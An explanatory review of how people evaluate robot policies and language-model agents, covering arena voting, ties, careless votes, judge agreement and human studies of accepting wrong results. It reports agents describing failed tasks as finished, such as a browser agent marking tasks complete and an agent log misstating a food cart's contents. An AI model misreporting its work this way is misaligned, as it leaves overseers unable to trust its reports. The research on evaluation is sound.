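A game's score shows researchers which agent did better, and most people can learn the rules of Frogger in a few minutes. Robots and *language-model agents*, in which a language model uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor, are harder to judge. One run can last many minutes and take dozens of steps. Users set different tasks, and an agent that is good at one may be poor at the next. The person judging may not know enough to check the result, and may have asked for help for that reason. A language-model agent also usually ends with a written report, in which it can describe a failed task as finished.

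### Robots judged by the people who run them

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared, at seven universities, seven policies for controlling a robot arm. The evaluators, mostly researchers on the project, ran the robots themselves. For each comparison, an evaluator arranged some objects, wrote an instruction and ran two randomly chosen policies one after the other from nearly the same starting conditions. The evaluator didn't know which policies they were. They scored each run from 0 to 100 for progress on the task, chose the policy they preferred and explained why. The main protocol describes a forced choice, but the appendix also allows ties and doesn't report how many there were.

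The evaluators made 612 comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, bringing the total to 4,284 runs. Atreya and colleagues then ranked the policies by their average progress in these runs. The ranking from people's choices matched this one better than the ranking from a conventional test, in which each policy made 44 attempts across 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons, or roughly five per pair of policies, were enough for a good match.

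This is good evidence that many choices together can rank robot policies, but the check isn't fully independent. The same people made the choices and gave the progress scores, and 1,224 of the 4,284 scored runs were the ones they had just compared. The conventional test was also at a disadvantage because it used different tasks from the final ranking. The results don't show how often a person picks the better policy in a single comparison, because a weaker policy will sometimes do better on one attempt.

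In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match their own progress scores. They preferred either the policy they had scored lower or one of two policies they had scored equally. In one tie, the evaluator chose the policy with "more decisive motions" because the other had succeeded "by chance after multiple attempts". The Frogger players similarly liked a frog that seemed to have a plan, but here the preference may be good judgement, since a robot that succeeds on its first try is probably more reliable than one that needs several. One could test this with Atreya and colleagues' data by checking whether the policy preferred in such ties also has the higher average over all its runs.

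The choice of tasks can also affect which policy ranks highest. The strongest policy usually won or tied when it had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but it lost or tied most comparisons on tasks that involved tools, such as wiping or stirring. Evaluators who favored cleaning tasks would have ranked it lower.

*RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares robots in simulation so that both can start from identical conditions. Evaluators watch two videos without knowing which policies they show, then choose one or call a tie. They also have to explain their choice in writing, which made their answers more accurate. Huber and colleagues' Pac-Man participants had to write explanations too, but the study had no group that didn't write them, so it couldn't show whether writing helped.

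### Voting on browser agents

Voting platforms for language-model agents follow the design of Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) adapted this design for agents that use the web. Paid participants submitted tasks that required visiting websites, such as comparing bus fares. Two randomly chosen agents attempted each task, and the participant saw their answers, a written record of their steps and an animation of the browser. After marking which steps had gone wrong, the participant voted for one agent or a tie. The researchers ignored "both bad" votes because they wanted to know which agent had got further even when both failed.

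In the study, 98 people cast 109 usable votes on five models, or about 11 votes for each pair, so the ranking is rough. To check the votes, the researchers showed 25 of the tasks to new participants, who took 57 seconds on average to choose.

| Comparison | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of new judges matched the original vote | 63.2% | 100% |
| New judges agreed with each other | 57.6% | 83% |

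The 63.2% figure matches 12 of 19 tasks, so the researchers probably left out some of the 25. With so few tasks, the true rate could be between about 40% and 80%. Most of the disagreement was over whether to call a tie. Anupam and colleagues conclude that people differ more in how large a difference they need to see before choosing an agent than in which agent they think is better. The 83% agreement rate fits this explanation. If people judge independently and all have the same chance of picking the more popular agent, that chance would have to be about 91% for them to agree that often.

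But agreement doesn't show that the more popular agent had done the task. The platform accepts any task a user submits, so it has no automatic check of success to compare with the votes. The winning agent used DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the five models that couldn't process images of the web page. In a separate test of 80 tasks on the BBC's website, it never detected the privacy notice covering part of the page, yet it marked its tasks as complete more often than any other agent. Voters may have favored it because it reported success, but it may also have performed better, since an agent that reads a page's underlying text doesn't always need to close a notice on top of it. Only checking the finished tasks could show whether it deserved the votes.

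All five models are now old, so their ranking is mainly of historical interest, but judging a run by its report is still a problem.

### When both agents fail

Leaving out "both bad" votes can hide how well the agents perform. Suppose two agents succeed or fail independently on each task, and voters always recognise success.

| Success rates | Both succeed | Only the better agent succeeds | Only the worse agent succeeds | Both fail |
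|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 72% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| 20% and 10% | 2% | 18% | 8% | 72% |

In both rows, the better agent wins 69% of the votes that name a winner. A ranking based only on those votes would look the same whether both agents usually work or both usually fail. This matters to a buyer, who may be better off with neither agent if both usually fail.

Some other platforms let judges give more answers. In *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), people compare two agents that search for information and write long reports. They can choose either agent, a tie or "both are bad", and can also rate single steps or passages. In *CoArena*, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) describe a platform they built for agents that operate a whole desktop computer. Judges watch replays of both runs and can also abstain, which separates "I can't tell" from "they are equally good", as Knox and colleagues did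 in their delivery game. The platform sends a random share of pairs to three judges instead of one, to measure how often judges agree. The paper's numbers are all simulated or illustrative, so they don't show how people use these options.

The available analyses don't report the share of "both bad" votes separately either. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), for example, removes these votes before ranking chatbots.

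### What a tie means

Ties are common in this kind of voting. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three collections of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 on text chatbots, 30,000 on models that interpret images and 24,000 on agents that search the web. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each were ties.

Tang and colleagues used four rating systems to predict each vote from the ones before it, and found that the predictions were slightly better when the systems ignored ties. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a tie as a sign of equal ability and move the two models' ratings closer together. If ties do show equal ability, using them should improve the predictions. On average, ignoring them raised the share of correct predictions by 0.5 to 3%, depending on the system. For the search agents, one system went from 43.9% correct to 45.0%. Leaving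 out the same number of votes at random didn't produce this gain.

The researchers then had a language model rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions from the text chats. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The difference between the two models' ratings had little effect on ties, which were 4 to 11% rarer only among the most unequal tenth of pairs.

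This can be reconciled with the standard tie models, in which a larger gap makes ties less likely, because those models concern the gap a person perceives on one question, while a rating averages over many. For example, two language models with very different ratings can both name the capital of France. Atreya and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their robot ranking became more accurate when they accounted for tasks that were too easy or too hard to separate the policies.

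A tie in these votes is therefore weak evidence that two agents are equally good, because the user may just have asked an easy question. It's less clear how far this holds for agents with long tasks, since the difficulty ratings covered only chatbots, which can answer most simple questions. Where agents often fail, many ties may come from hard tasks instead.

### Careless votes

Most visitors to a public voting site are not paid for correct answers and can click without reading. To estimate the possible damage, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) replaced 10% of real votes with random ones, and two of the three models examined moved by five places in the ranking. Careless votes are hard to remove because they often look the same as honest votes between two answers of similar quality.

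The later paper *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that rankings can be even more fragile. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, can change the top of a ranking if the leaders are nearly level and the votes are specifically chosen. Removing three votes at random would usually change nothing. Still, the order of the top two models may carry almost no information for someone choosing between them.

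The 2024 paper suggests looking for careless people instead of careless votes, by checking whether each person's choices fit with everyone else's. This requires knowing who cast each vote, but the Chatbot Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* don't identify voters. Researchers therefore can't use those data to estimate how many people guess, or to adjust for people who may have cast many votes.

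The 2024 paper also suggests asking voters for a written reason, and the later result from *RobotArena ∞* supports this. However, fewer unpaid visitors may vote if they have to write one.

### What agreement between judges shows

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of paired agent runs. Each pair shows two attempts at the same task, with every message, tool call and tool response. The set is mainly for testing automatic judges, but two people also independently chose the better run in 291 of the pairs.

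They report agreement as *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The last column below assumes that chance agreement is 50%, as it would be if each annotator chose the first and second run equally often.

| Kind of task | Pairs | Kappa | Approximate agreement |
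|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 0.86 | 93% |
| Coping without a suitable tool | 80 | 0.81 | 91% |
| Recovering from errors | 80 | 0.75 | 88% |
| Complex planning | 80 | 0.71 | 86% |

These figures are high, but kappa measures agreement, not correctness. Two annotators who always chose the run with the longer final report would have a kappa of 1, even if that run was often the worse one. The table also compares the annotators only with each other, not with the benchmark's official answers, which came from language models.

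The way the researchers selected pairs made agreement more likely. Three language models scored every run from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded cases that stayed ambiguous after a further review. They kept a pair only if a separate, direct comparison of the two runs also favored the higher-scoring run. Some of the remaining pairs still differed by only one point. The annotators also worked from written criteria for each kind of task, whereas ordinary users have no such criteria and also encounter ambiguous cases. In BrowserArena, users set the tasks and judges had no detailed rubric. Its 83% agreement without ties corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66 under the same assumption.

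Agreement was lowest for complex planning, which tends to involve longer runs. Wang and colleagues found that automatic judges became much less accurate as runs grew longer. They didn't report human agreement by length, so it's unclear whether people have the same difficulty.

### Accepting work that is wrong

Studies in which people check a single piece of work give more direct evidence about persuasive mistakes, because the researchers know whether the work is correct. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. All the participants worked at a large technology company.

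In the first study, people used the agent themselves and often missed its mistakes. One person used it to order food and read in its log that the cart contained three items, when it contained only two. Another task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. For six people, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of them noticed.

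In the second study, people judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence and 65% with a checklist of what the task required. People most often accepted a wrong result because the agent's process looked reasonable. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so part of the difference may be due to how hard the errors were to spot.

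In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with links to the evidence and compared this new interface with the agent's usual log. They used runs by OpenAI's GPT-5, half of which had wrong results. People judged 73% of results correctly with the log and 77% with the new interface. The published averages imply the counts below. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Result and answer | Usual log: answers (confidence) | New interface: answers (confidence) |
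|---|---|---|
| Wrong result, rejected | 13 (3.54) | 13 (4.23) |
| Wrong result, accepted | 11 (3.64) | 11 (4.82) |
| Correct result, accepted | 22 (5.05) | 24 (4.71) |
| Correct result, rejected | 2 (1.50) | 0 |

With either interface, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results (46%). The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer correct results. With the usual log, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a correct one. With the new interface, this difference disappeared. The checklist's green ticks may have contributed, because they were based on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

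Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar problem with code. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, they had planted a mistake that the supplied tests didn't detect. For example, the code for one task ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

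They fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the supplied tests, but often they just reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, their checks produced evidence that could have revealed the mistake, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

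Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This supports the worry that people delegate work they can't check.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked predicted whether they caught the mistake better than their confidence did. They rated their thoroughness an average of 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the mistake and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent longer on the tasks where they caught it, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. BrowserArena's second group of judges spent 57 seconds per choice, which left little time for checks of this kind.

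These figures don't estimate how often people accept bad work in daily life, because both studies included far more errors than people may see in normal use. The share of hidden coding mistakes that people fixed also varied by task, from 8% to 75%. Current agents probably make fewer mistakes on tasks this short, which could make people less watchful. There is a hint of this in the coding study, where people fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the effect needs a larger test.

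### Which findings from games carry over

The gap between confidence and accuracy carries over most clearly to language-model agents. Improved videos of Frogger made people more accurate but not significantly more confident, while the checklist for browser agents raised people's confidence with little gain in accuracy. In both cases, confidence was a poor guide to whether the display had helped. The new evidence concerns single results, though, and seeing two may help. If one agent reports that an aquarium pass saves $40 and another reports $95, the user knows that at least one is wrong. But if both agents make the same mistake, the user gets no such warning.

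Choosing the right situation also seems to matter for language-model agents, as it does for robots. People could hardly tell simulated robots apart in random crowds, and users' easy questions similarly produce many ties between chatbots. Kovuru and Jannu's platform more often pairs agents whose current ratings make the outcome uncertain. This refines a ranking efficiently, but voters see more closely matched pairs, on which they are likely to make more mistakes.

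Other findings from games haven't been tested on robots or language-model agents. The robot and voting studies always show people two attempts at the same task, so they can't measure how much this helps compared with separate demonstrations. They also use whole runs, or records of them, and don't test whether a program could pick out the few steps that would reveal the better agent. None of these studies measures how accuracy rises with the difference in success rates, or how often people guess.

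Tasks with automatic checks would make such tests possible. Researchers could show people pairs in which one agent succeeded and the other failed, without revealing the result of the check, and ask which agent did better and whether they had guessed. They could also replace the agents' final reports with plainer or more polished ones to measure how many people choose the failed run because of its report.
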